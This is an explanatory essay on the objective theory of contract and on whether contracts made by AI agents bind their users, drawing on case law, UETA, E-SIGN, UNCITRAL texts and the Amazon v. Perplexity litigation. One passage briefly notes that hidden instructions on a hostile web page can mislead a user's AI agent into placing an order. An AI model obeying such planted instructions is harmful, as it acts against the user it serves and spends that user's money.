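# The objective theory of contract and whether AI agents can form binding agreements

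## How the common law decides whether people have agreed

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Under the objective theory of contract, judges decide whether two parties have agreed by asking how a reasonable person in the other party's position would understand each party's outward words and conduct. The rival subjective theory requires an actual meeting of minds. The choice between them matters for software because a program can produce words of acceptance without anyone intending to accept. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the 'Objective' Theory of Contracts*, sees this as a reason to doubt that outward signs were ever all that mattered.

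### Lucy v. Zehmer

Most American law students learn the rule from a dispute over a farm. On December 20, 1952, W. O. Lucy, a lumberman and farmer, brought a partly filled bottle of whiskey to the restaurant that A. H. Zehmer ran in McKenney, Virginia. Zehmer owned the 471.6-acre Ferguson farm, which he had bought more than ten years earlier for $11,000. The two men drank and talked, and Lucy bet that Zehmer would not take $50,000 for it. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, beginning with "I". Lucy pointed out that Mrs. Zehmer would have to sign too, so Zehmer tore it up and wrote another beginning with "We". In it he identified the farm, stated the price and made the sale conditional on the title satisfying the buyer. Both Zehmers signed. Lucy put the paper in his pocket and offered $5 to seal the bargain, but Zehmer refused the money.

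The parties in *Lucy v. Zehmer* disputed what Zehmer had been thinking, and Justice Buchanan (1954) set out both men's testimony. Lucy testified that Zehmer had turned down the $5 because a signed agreement made it unnecessary. Zehmer testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine", that he had written the note as a bluff to make Lucy admit he did not have $50,000, and that he had immediately told Lucy this was the liquor talking. He also said that his wife had at first refused to sign and gave in only when he whispered that it was a joke.

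Lucy sued for specific performance, an order that the Zehmers transfer the land for the agreed price. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but Virginia's highest court reversed the decision on two grounds. The first was that Zehmer had probably been serious. The men had discussed the sale for at least forty minutes, rewritten the note to meet an objection and provided for an examination of title, and nobody had asked for the paper back when Lucy took it. Zehmer's lawyer conceded that his client had not been too drunk to make a contract.

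The second ground made the case famous, though the court did not strictly need it. Buchanan wrote that even if Zehmer had been joking, he had kept the joke to himself, and a man whose words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe he intends a real agreement cannot later plead that he did not. Both Zehmers testified that Lucy was not supposed to hear the whisper, so their best evidence of a joke was also evidence that they had hidden it from him.

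Richman and Schmelzer (2012), in *When Money Grew on Trees*, dispute the court's reading of the evening. Using local records and family histories, they found that Lucy was a middleman for Virginia's booming pulp-and-paper industry, that brokers like him were competing for timberland across the region, and that he earned about $142,000 from the land and its resources within eight years of winning. They argue that if the judges had known of the land rush and the dubious sales it produced, a reasonable person might have seemed to them less likely to take Zehmer at his word. The profit figure alone does not prove this, since a seller can seriously agree to a poor price. It is harder to answer their wider point that the court decides what the "reasonable person" knows about the setting, so a different account of the setting can change whether the court finds a contract.

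### The test, step by step

A court applies the rule in three steps. It first establishes what the party now denying the contract said or did. It then asks how a reasonable person in the other party's position, knowing what that party knew, would have understood those words or actions. Finally, it asks whether the other party actually understood them that way.

Because the last inquiry is about a real person's state of mind, even *Lucy v. Zehmer* is not purely objective. Buchanan found both that Lucy was warranted in believing in the sale and that he "actually" believed in it. As proof, he noted that Lucy had arranged the next day for his brother to take a half share, had hired a lawyer on the Monday to examine the title, and had written on January 2 to say he was ready to pay in cash. Buchanan also repeated the rule in the first *Restatement of Contracts* that a speaker's undisclosed intention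 is immaterial unless the other side knows of it. An early casebook that printed the decision included a question for students about what should happen if Lucy had known that Zehmer was joking; on the court's reasoning, Lucy should lose.

An older Missouri case, *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods* (1907), has the same structure. An employee whose yearly contract had run out told his boss in the busy season that he would quit unless he got another year. The boss answered, "Go ahead, you're all right", and told him to get his salesmen out and not worry. The boss later testified that he had not meant this as a renewal. The appeal court held that the boss's private meaning did not matter if a reasonable man would have understood his words as a promise of employment and Embry had understood them that way.

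*Contract as Agreement* (Solan 2007) works through the combinations that arise when the listener's belief counts as well as the speaker's, with the following results.

| Would a reasonable person hear a promise? | Did the speaker mean one? | Did the other party believe there was one? | Is there a contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes (Zehmer, on his own story) |
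| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

The third and fourth rows are hard to reconcile with the view that appearances decide everything. In the third, two people appear to make a deal, but neither takes it seriously, and no court will enforce it. In the fourth, the parties use terms an outsider would not understand, but they understand each other perfectly and have a contract. Outward appearance decides the result only in the second and last rows, where the two parties' minds differ. Solan's table is hard to fault as a description of who wins, but many contract scholars reject his inference that the objective theory is fundamentally a way of proving actual agreement.

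Agreement is one of several requirements for a contract, and courts judge most of the others by outward signs too. An offer is a proposal that a reasonable recipient would take as an invitation to close the deal by saying yes. Acceptance is the recipient's outward agreement to the terms offered, by words, by a signature or by starting to perform. Consideration is what each side gives or promises in exchange for what the other gives or promises, so a promise of a gift normally lacks it. Intention to be bound means that the parties appear to be making a legal commitment rather than, say, a social arrangement. American courts, however, do not require anyone to have thought about legal consequences, and ask only whether the parties showed that they wanted none.

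### Holmes, Hand and the Restatement

The writer most closely associated with the objective theory is Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Boston lawyer and later a justice of the US Supreme Court. Holmes opposed the "will theory", which English treatise writers had taken from the German jurist Savigny and which held that contractual duties come from the joined wills of the parties. O'Gorman, in *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law*, attributes this opposition to Holmes's belief that legal duties rest on public policy, meaning what is expedient for the community, and that attention to private will distracts judges from asking which rule works best. In an 1896 letter, Holmes complained that nobody had ever used a more unfortunate phrase than "meeting of the minds".

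In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes wrote that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs", meaning that the parties must have said the same thing, even if they didn't mean the same thing. His example is a written contract to deliver a lecture that mentions no date. One party thinks the lecture must be given within a week, and the other thinks it can be given whenever the lecturer is ready. A court will read the contract as requiring the lecture within a reasonable time and hold both parties to that, although neither of them intended it.

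In *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank* (1911), in a passage Solan quotes at the start of his article, Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York, wrote that contractual duties arise "by the mere force of law" from what the parties do or, more often, say. Even if twenty bishops proved that a party had meant something other than the usual meaning of his words, he would still be held to that meaning. Lawyers remember the bishops, but quotations often omit the exception that follows, for "mutual mistake, or something else of the sort". Hand also recognized that the words ordinarily accompany a known intent. *Learned Hand and the Objective Theory of Contract Interpretation* points out that his reputation as a pure objectivist rests on three opinions and is hard to reconcile with his looser approach to statutes.

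The standard American formulation is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. It summarizes the common law and is not legislation, but American courts cite it often. Under section 17, a contract requires consideration and a bargain in which the parties manifest mutual assent. Under section 18, each party manifests assent by making a promise or by beginning or completing performance. Section 19 would have decided Zehmer's case, because it provides that a party's conduct may manifest assent "even though he does not in fact assent" (quoted in Cooley Law School's *The Three Lucys of Contract Lore*).

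Section 19 still has a mental requirement. Conduct counts as assent only if the person intends the conduct and knows, or has reason to know, that the other side may infer assent from it. The person need not intend to make a contract. Zehmer meant to write and sign the note, and he had reason to know how Lucy would read it. Someone whose hand another person forces across the page does not meet the first condition.

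### When outward agreement is not enough

*Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864, is the usual example of a deal that looked complete but was not. The buyer agreed to take a cargo of cotton "to arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called *Peerless* were sailing from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer meant the October ship and the seller meant the December one. When the December cotton arrived, the buyer refused it, and the court held that he did not have to accept it.

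Holmes's lecture *Contract. III. Void and Voidable* (1881) rejects the natural, subjective explanation that the parties' minds never met. Holmes argued that they failed to agree because each "said a different thing", since a proper name stands for one individual object. If there had been only one *Peerless*, and the buyer had said that name by mistake while thinking of a ship called *Peri*, he would have had to take the cotton. The argument is clever, but a bystander would have heard both men say the same word, and could discover that they said different things only by asking which ship each had in mind. Holmes also had to concede that a party might have been held to the other's meaning if he had known which ship the other meant and had known that the other took him to mean the same one. O'Gorman notes that this concession brings back some inquiry into the parties' subjective understanding.

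The *Restatement (Second)* deals with the problem more openly. Under section 20, parties who attach materially different meanings to their words have no agreement if neither knew or had reason to know what the other meant, or if both did. If only one of them knew, or only one had reason to know, there is a contract on the other party's meaning. Section 201 applies the same scheme to the interpretation of contracts, but begins with a subjective rule that if both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs even if a stranger would read the term differently.

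The leading English statement comes from *Smith v. Hughes* (1871). A farmer sold oats by sample to a racehorse trainer, who wanted old oats, found that these were new, and refused to pay. The court ordered a new trial because the jury might have confused two different mistakes. If the trainer was wrong only about the age of the oats, the sale bound him, even if the farmer saw the error and kept quiet. If the trainer thought the farmer was *promising* old oats, and the farmer knew he thought so, the farmer could not hold him to the sale. Justice Blackburn stated the general rule that a man who behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he is assenting to the other party's terms is bound as if he had meant to assent, provided the other party enters into the contract "upon that belief". That proviso is the third inquiry again. Blackburn borrowed the rule from *Freeman v. Cooke* (1848),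 a case about estoppel, the doctrine that stops a person from denying an appearance he has led someone else to rely on.

A party who knows that the other has made a slip has not relied on any such appearance. In *Hartog v. Colin and Shields* (1939), a seller quoted prices for skins by the pound when he meant by the piece. The buyer knew what he meant and so could not enforce the bargain. A unilateral mistake, meaning one made by only one party, does not normally release that party from a contract, but it did here because the buyer knew of it. The other side's fault in contributing to a mistake can have a similar effect. In *Scriven v. Hindley* (1913), a bidder at an auction bid for tow, a cheap fibre, believing it was hemp, partly because the lots were confusingly arranged. He was not bound either.

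English lawyers have argued over why these buyers and sellers escape. *The Objective Theory of Contract and the Rule in L'Estrange v. Graucob* (1974), in the *Canadian Bar Review*, describes two versions of the objective test that J. R. Spencer distinguished. A court may take the words as the addressee reasonably understood them, or as a "reasonable fly on the wall" would have. Spencer attributed the second version to the American treatise writer Samuel Williston and to Lord Denning, who said in *Solle v. Butcher* (1950) that parties who agree to all outward appearances have a contract until a court sets it aside. Under the first version there was never a contract in *Hartog*, while under the second there was one that a judge could cancel as a matter of fairness. The difference matters when the buyer resells the goods. If there was never a contract, the buyer has nothing to pass on, but if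 there was one that a court later cancels, an innocent third person who bought the goods before the cancellation may keep them.

Spencer's best example against the fly-on-the-wall test is a pair of immigrants with little English who agree on the sale of a "bull", both believing the word means a cow. An eavesdropper would report a contract for a bull, which neither wants. Denning had accepted this kind of result in *Rose v. Pim*. Both sides meant to deal in feveroles, but he held them to a contract for horsebeans because that was the word they had used. The 1974 article replies that neither Williston nor Denning really believed in the fly-on-the-wall test, and that there is nothing absurd in letting the outward words stand so long as a court can relieve the parties afterwards. Under section 201 of the *Restatement (Second)*, the immigrants would have a contract for a cow. The addressee's viewpoint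 also fits the decided cases better, as the 1974 article concedes to Spencer. English judges have since moved further from Denning, and in 2002 the Court of Appeal declined to follow his judgment in *Solle v. Butcher* on mistake.

### How old the rule is

Historians disagree about where the objective theory of contract came from. Grant Gilmore, a professor at Yale, gave the best-known account in *The Death of Contract* (1974). He argued that Christopher Columbus Langdell of Harvard invented a general law of contract in 1871, Holmes gave it its philosophy, including the objective theory, and Williston spread the result. Lawrence Friedman and Morton Horwitz emphasized different people and dates but described a similar change, in which nineteenth-century judges replaced a subjective approach with an objective one that suited a national market.

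Perillo (2000) argues in *The Origins of the Objective Theory of Contract Formation and Interpretation* that all three are wrong, and that objective approaches have dominated the common law "since time immemorial". He starts with *Doctor and Student*, a sixteenth-century dialogue in which a student of the common law explains to a theologian that man's law cannot judge "the intent inward in the heart". If a man promises another twenty pounds to marry his daughter, and the marriage takes place, he owes the money even if he never thought himself bound. About twenty years later, Chief Justice Brook defended decisions that defeated intentions plain to everyone. In one case he cited, a landholder's deed giving up his grazing rights in an abbot's land was void because it failed to name the abbot.

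Perillo explains the rise of the objective theory by a change in the rules of evidence. In the early nineteenth century, the parties to a lawsuit could not testify in it. Many judges spoke of a meeting of minds by mid-century, but they had only outward evidence of one, such as letters, signatures and the testimony of disinterested witnesses. When legislatures lifted the ban, any party could swear to a secret intention that nobody could disprove, and judges responded by ruling such testimony irrelevant. On this account, the objective theory gave a name to an old practice that the rules of evidence no longer enforced, and Holmes publicised an approach that courts had taken a dozen years before he published.

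The dates support Perillo, since Blackburn gave his rule in *Smith v. Hughes* ten years before Holmes's lectures were published, and took it from an older case. But Gilmore was right that the subjective theory had supporters. Frederick Pollock's treatise of 1876 and William Anson's of 1879 both relied on Savigny, so Holmes had real opponents among treatise writers, though not many in the reported cases. Perillo accepts that subjective thinking changed results in some areas, including offers whose maker died or went insane before acceptance, and relief for mistake and duress. Holmes contributed an argument for the objective approach that did not depend on anybody's will.

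Perillo also observes that there is no single objective theory, because a judge can take the standpoint of the speaker, the listener, a particular trade or the general public. *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* (Cohen, 2026) develops that observation into four theories, each dominant in a different part of contract law. "Objective as manifested", the test in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, governs offer and acceptance. Under it, a court considers what one party showed the other and how the other reasonably understood it. "Objective as written" treats a document as the best evidence of intent, which explains why a signed writing can exclude evidence of what the parties said beforehand. "Objective as average" supplies an external standard where the parties left a gap, as with the reasonable time in Holmes's lecture contract. "Objective as evidentiary" admits every kind of proof of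 intention except the parties' own testimony, and Cohen finds it mainly in the defences, including duress, misrepresentation and unilateral mistake.

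## Whose agreement it is when software accepts

An online shop's software accepts an order that no employee reviews. If the shop later refuses to deliver, the customer has to establish that such an exchange can form a contract, and that the contract binds the shop rather than the firm that wrote the software or nobody at all. Legislators have dealt with these points in separate provisions, answering the first quite firmly and leaving much of the second to older law.

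### Deals that nobody reviewed

The objective theory of contract does not fully solve the problem. Section 19 of the *Restatement (Second)* requires intended conduct, and nobody at the shop intended to send this customer this acceptance. The shop could therefore argue that it did nothing for a reasonable person to interpret.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) defeats that argument. Every American state except New York has enacted this model statute, which applies where the parties have agreed, expressly or by their behaviour, to deal electronically. Its rules on software cover the "automated transaction", in which no individual ordinarily reviews what one or both sides do. In one example from the official comment, a customer orders books from a website whose machine takes and confirms the order. In another, a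 carmaker's computer sends orders to a parts supplier. That transaction is automated even if an employee of the supplier reads and accepts each order, because no human is involved on the carmaker's side. The program acting for either side is an "electronic agent".

Under the first of Section 14's three paragraphs, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract by interacting "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An AI agent that buys and an AI agent that sells could therefore settle a price. According to the official comment, a party cannot object that no human intended anything at the time, because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". The comment thus places the intention at the moment when someone set the machine to work. This suits the carmaker, which chose in advance when its computer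 should order and how much. The rule is a poorer fit for a traveller who tells an AI agent to find a cheap week in Portugal, because the traveller meant to have some contract but never had in mind the particular one the agent made.

The second paragraph covers an individual who deals with an electronic agent. It includes cases where she does something she is free to refuse to do, and knows or has reason to know that this will cause the program to complete the transaction. The wording is close to section 19 of the *Restatement*. In the comment's illustration, a visitor who enters a website without identifying herself or agreeing to anything has no legal relationship with its owner. If an opening screen limits her to personal use of the information, and she clicks "agree" to get in, the limit binds her. When an AI agent asks for its user's approval before paying, the purchase will usually fall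 under this paragraph, because a person has then dealt with the seller's automated checkout.

The third paragraph leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. If a seller's chatbot offers a discount that the seller's standard conditions rule out, UETA does not settle which prevails.

Congress passed a parallel federal statute in 2000, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). Under 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), a court may not deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN applies to transactions that affect interstate or foreign commerce, so it also reaches deals in New York.

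The international rules come from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which prepares treaties and model statutes. Article 12 of its 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts covers contracts that an automated message system forms with a person or with another such system. A court may not refuse to enforce such a contract solely because no natural person reviewed the system's individual actions or the resulting contract. The treaty applies only to parties with places of business in different countries and excludes consumer purchases.

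Article 5 of UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting contains a similar rule, which a secretariat note (UNCITRAL, 2026) describes as a refinement and expansion of article 12. The new rule protects each step, such as an offer or acceptance, as well as the finished contract. A bracketed paragraph, which states may omit, extends it to contracts that an automated system performs. Article 1 defines an automated system as one that can act without necessary human review, and adds that it may work in a "deterministic or non-deterministic manner". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, while many AI models do not. A party to a deal made by an AI agent therefore cannot argue that the Model Law covers only software with fixed rules. UETA's definition of an electronic agent is also broad enough to include AI models, although its drafters had preset programming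 in mind.

All four texts remove an objection, but none makes every automated deal valid. Their operative words are "may be formed", "solely" and "sole ground". UETA's comments illustrate the limit with an example in which one person emails an offer to buy widgets for delivery next Tuesday and the other emails an acceptance. A court may not disregard the emails just because they are electronic, and they count as writing, but the agreement is still unenforceable because the law on sales of goods requires a written quantity and neither email states one. Two AI agents that exchange messages without settling what is for sale have no contract. An output also fails to form a contract if no reasonable recipient would have taken it as acceptance.

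### Whose act it was

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". That is nearly circular by itself, but the official comment explains that a person's acts include those of her human agents and those of an electronic agent, "i.e., the tool, of the person". The comment gives three examples of purchase orders attributable to the buyer. The buyer types her name on one, an employee with authority types it on another, and a computer programmed to reorder stock issues the third.

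The drafters admitted that this might seem obvious, but they wanted to make sure that nobody attributed a record to a machine "as opposed to the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were usually the same business, or a business and its contractor. With an AI agent they are commonly strangers, a developer who trains and hosts the model and a customer who gives it a task. The comment's phrase could refer to either, but its example of the reordering computer points to the customer, as does the statute's prefatory note, which says that the actions of electronic agents will bind "the user of the machine".

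Attribution must also be proved, and section 9 permits any kind of proof, including evidence that a password or other security procedure worked. The comment notes that a business may need such evidence to overcome a claim that a hacker intervened. An order that a thief places with a stolen password is not the account holder's act. An order is harder to classify when hidden instructions on a hostile web page have misled the account holder's own AI agent into placing it. The software is still the account holder's tool, which favours attribution, but the comment allows for fraud and other invalidating causes, and section 9 was not written to address this kind of interference.

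Even after a court attributes a message to someone, its effect under section 9 depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law. A message attributed to a firm may, for example, be only a request for a quotation. E-SIGN provides even less guidance because its "legally attributable" condition contains no test of attribution. A court has to find one elsewhere, usually in state law.

Article 7 of the Model Law gives a more definite rule for attributing automated actions. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, it governs between them. A trading platform's rules might provide that any order sent with a member's digital key is that member's order. Without such a procedure, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce instead attributed it to the person who programmed the system or had it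 programmed. The change suits AI agents, because a traveller who sends one to book a hotel has programmed nothing but is plainly using it to make a contract. In its 2026 note, UNCITRAL's secretariat suggests that the new rule could also serve as the default outside contracts.

Under paragraph 3 of article 7, nobody can defeat attribution solely because "the outcome was unexpected". If a restaurant's AI agent orders 400 kilograms of flour where the owner expected 40, the order is still the restaurant's. Paragraph 4 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules, so the owner may still have relief under the law of mistake, or under special provisions such as section 10 of UETA and the optional article 8 of the Model Law.

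The Model Law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL's secretariat reports that countries still adopt its electronic-commerce texts unevenly, so in many disputes article 7 will be at most a persuasive statement of what the rule should be.

### A tool or an agent

Users are responsible for what their software does, even if they did not write it and cannot predict it. According to the official comment to section 2 of UETA, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". An electronic agent is therefore not a legal agent, despite its name.

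The drafters assumed that software could act only within its preset programming, but they thought it conceivable that, within the statute's useful life, electronic agents would be able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, on computers that might learn from experience and devise their own instructions. If such agents appeared, the drafters wrote, courts could interpret the definition of electronic agent accordingly.

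They did not say whether the user's responsibility should change as well. The user chooses to deploy the software, expects to benefit, and can set a budget or insist on approving each purchase, while the seller can do none of this. These reasons for holding the user responsible apply to an AI agent at least as strongly as to a program that reorders car parts. They are also better reasons than the software's lack of a will of its own, which would support the rule less with every gain in autonomy.

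Agency law offers another explanation of why one party's words can bind someone else. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Both must be persons in the legal sense, able to hold rights and owe duties. A comment to section 1.04 expressly excludes computer programs, describing them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It treats a malfunction that neither designer nor user anticipated like that of any other instrument.

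Whether software is treated as a legal agent or a tool can change the result. A legal agent binds the principal only within the limits of its authority, although apparent authority and ratification can extend those limits. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to spend at most $500 and it agrees to pay $900. If the software were a legal agent, the user could first argue that it had no power to make the deal. If it is a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so the $900 order is the user's own act and she must seek relief under the law of mistake. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), preferred the agency approach partly because limits on authority would allocate the risk of error more sensibly.

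Their proposal gives sellers less protection than they would have with a human agent. A human agent who exceeds her authority is usually liable to the other party for having implied that she had it. An AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so a seller who lost the contract because the software lacked authority could not recover from the agent. Making the software a legal person would let the seller sue it, but somebody would still have to fund it. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that AI agents should not receive legal personhood however closely they resemble human agents, and that humans remain responsible for what they do. For ordinary purchases, the tool account better describes current American law, though a court could borrow the idea of authority without calling the software an agent.

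### Attribution in the courts

Judges were holding businesses to contracts made through machines long before these statutes. In *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to an automatic car park in London. The ticket referred to conditions posted inside, one of which excluded liability for injuries to customers, and the driver was hurt when he came back for his car. Lord Denning held that the company made its offer through the notice at the entrance. The driver accepted it when his car turned the light from red to green and the machine issued the ticket, so the printed words came too late to change the contract. Denning observed that objecting to such a machine would have no effect. The other two judges agreed that the company was liable because it had not given enough notice of the condition, and did not need Denning's account of exactly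 when the contract was formed.

Nobody in the case doubted that the company was a party to the contract. But its machine only repeated an offer whose terms people had already set, and a driver could not bargain with it. An AI agent may draft the offer itself and revise it in reply to what the customer writes. A court would then have to look for agreement in the exchange, much as it would if two people had haggled by email.

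In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a motorist had an accident after his insurance lapsed, and State Farm's computer then reinstated the policy so that it covered the accident. The insurer argued that it was not responsible for what the computer had done. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit disagreed, because a computer works only from the information and directions that its human programmers supply. The reinstatement resulted from mistakes by the insurer's own staff, and processing it by machine did not change the insurer's responsibility. That reasoning is sound for the computers of the time, but less secure for an AI model whose odd decision nobody can trace to any instruction. The Model Law reaches the same result in that case without requiring a human mistake, because it does not treat surprise as a defence.

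Commentators on AI and contracts often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), though the decision did not rest on contract. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt consulted a chatbot on the airline's website. The chatbot said that a traveller could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the claim and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument remarkable. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

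The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a tort that compensates people who reasonably rely on a careless false statement. It did not find that the chatbot had made Moffatt an offer, or that the two sides had a contract for the lower fare. The case is therefore good evidence that a company cannot deny responsibility for its chatbot's statements, but weak evidence that a chatbot can commit the company to a new contract. Small-claims decisions of this kind also do not bind other courts.

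An American appeals court considered an AI agent more directly in August 2026, but again did not decide a contract claim. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an "Assistant" that shops on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. In March a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off password-protected parts of the site while the case continued. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that the result depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.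 Because those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

The tool account is central to the opinion. The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents of this kind, and limited their holding to computer access on the facts before them. The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contacted the website directly.

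That last distinction should matter much less to a contract of sale. The order comes from the customer's account, is paid for with the customer's card and is delivered to the customer's address. A reasonable seller would take the customer to be the buyer, whichever computer sent the final click and whether or not the seller knew that software did the shopping.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an AI agent is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

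If the user is the one who acts, the user may also be the one who breaks the site's rules. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, asks where this leaves Perplexity's customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon at first suspended customers' accounts and then changed its mind. It also suggests that users may be the more appropriate target because a principal answers for an agent's conduct. Treating the Assistant as a tool can also make users responsible, without requiring the Assistant to be anyone's legal agent.

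On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that access by an unauthorized AI agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Under that wording, Amazon's contract is with its customers. A customer's acceptance does not by itself bind the company whose software she uses, so to hold a developer to the same conditions in contract, Amazon would have to show that the developer had also agreed to them.

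## When an AI agent agrees to something its user did not want

In a hypothetical case, a firm tells its AI agent to buy 100 widgets at $10 each, but the seller receives an order for 1,000, ships them and bills the firm $10,000 instead of $1,000. Under the attribution rules in section 9 of UETA and article 7 of the Model Law, the order will normally count as the firm's own. But the law lets people out of some deals they have made, and whether the firm can get out of this one depends on how the extra zero got into the order, what the seller knew about it, and what the firm did once the goods arrived.

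### A garbled message and a typing mistake

Suppose first that the AI agent orders 100 widgets and the number changes to 1,000 on its way to the seller. Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors in messages between the parties, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws illustrated it with these same quantities. The section's first paragraph applies only if the two sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting such changes. If one side follows the procedure, the other does not, and the procedure would have caught the change, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of the altered message. For example, if the parties agreed that the seller's computer would repeat every quantity back before shipping, and the computer skipped that step, the firm can refuse the widgets and owes nothing. The drafters reasoned that the side that neglected the procedure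 was in the best position to prevent the problem.

Where there is no such agreement, section 10 leaves the matter to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. A court would probably ask whose equipment changed the number. If the seller's server corrupted the order, the firm has a good case, since a party can often get out of a contract when the other side's fault caused the mistake. If the firm's server corrupted it and the seller had no reason to suspect an error, the firm will probably have to pay.

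Suppose an employee of the firm places the order herself, and types 1,000 into the seller's ordering software when she means 100. Section 10(2) protects an individual who makes an error in dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the software gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the seller about it and say she did not intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, and she must not have used them or gained any benefit from them. The seller cannot exclude this protection by contract.

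If the employee telephones as soon as she notices the error and sends the boxes back, the firm should owe nothing. If the firm opens one box and keeps the 100 widgets it wanted, it could lose the right to undo the order, because that right covers only the whole order and using some of the goods counts as a benefit. If the seller's software had displayed the quantity and asked her to approve it, she would have had an opportunity to correct the error, and only the ordinary law of mistake could help her.

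The wording of section 10(2) does not support some commentators' view that it also lets users reverse an AI agent's errors. The paragraph covers only errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's software. When the firm's AI agent picks the wrong number, no individual has made the error, and the software at fault is the firm's own. Official comment 4 also confines the paragraph to human error. It leaves a "system error" by an electronic agent to the agreed security procedure, if there is one, and otherwise to the law of mistake. Comments are not legislation, but this one adds little to the text. The paragraph would also work badly for AI agents. A confirmation screen helps a person because she sees 1,000 and remembers that she wanted 100, whereas an AI agent that has settled on 1,000 may confirm it.

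Section 10(2) can still apply when the AI is on the seller's side. A shopper who mistypes a quantity to a shop's chatbot is dealing with another person's electronic agent, and can rely on the provision if the chatbot completes the order without checking.

### The AI agent picks the number

Suppose next that the AI agent misreads a stock report and orders 1,000 from a seller who receives orders of this size every week and so has no reason to doubt it. The firm's best defense is unilateral mistake. Under section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party can avoid a contract if she was wrong about a basic assumption on which she made it and the error makes the exchange materially worse for her. She must also show either that enforcement would be unconscionable or that the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

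Even then she fails if she bears the risk of the mistake under section 154. She bears it if the contract says so, or if she knew her knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway. A court can also assign her the risk if that is reasonable in the circumstances.

The firm can fairly say it assumed that its AI agent would keep to 100. But the seller did not know of the error or cause it, so the firm has to argue that enforcement would be unconscionable, which is hard when it has received 1,000 sound widgets at the ordinary price. Section 154 also counts against the firm, because it chose to let the software order without review. The firm will most likely have to pay the $10,000.

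Treating the AI agent as a legal agent would probably not release the firm from the order. The firm would argue that it had authorized only 100 widgets, and the seller would reply that the AI agent had apparent authority to buy more. The firm had connected the AI agent to its trade account and payment details, which gave the seller reason to believe that orders from that account were authorized. The AI agent's own assurance that it was allowed to buy 1,000 would not help the seller, since the appearance of authority has to come from the principal.

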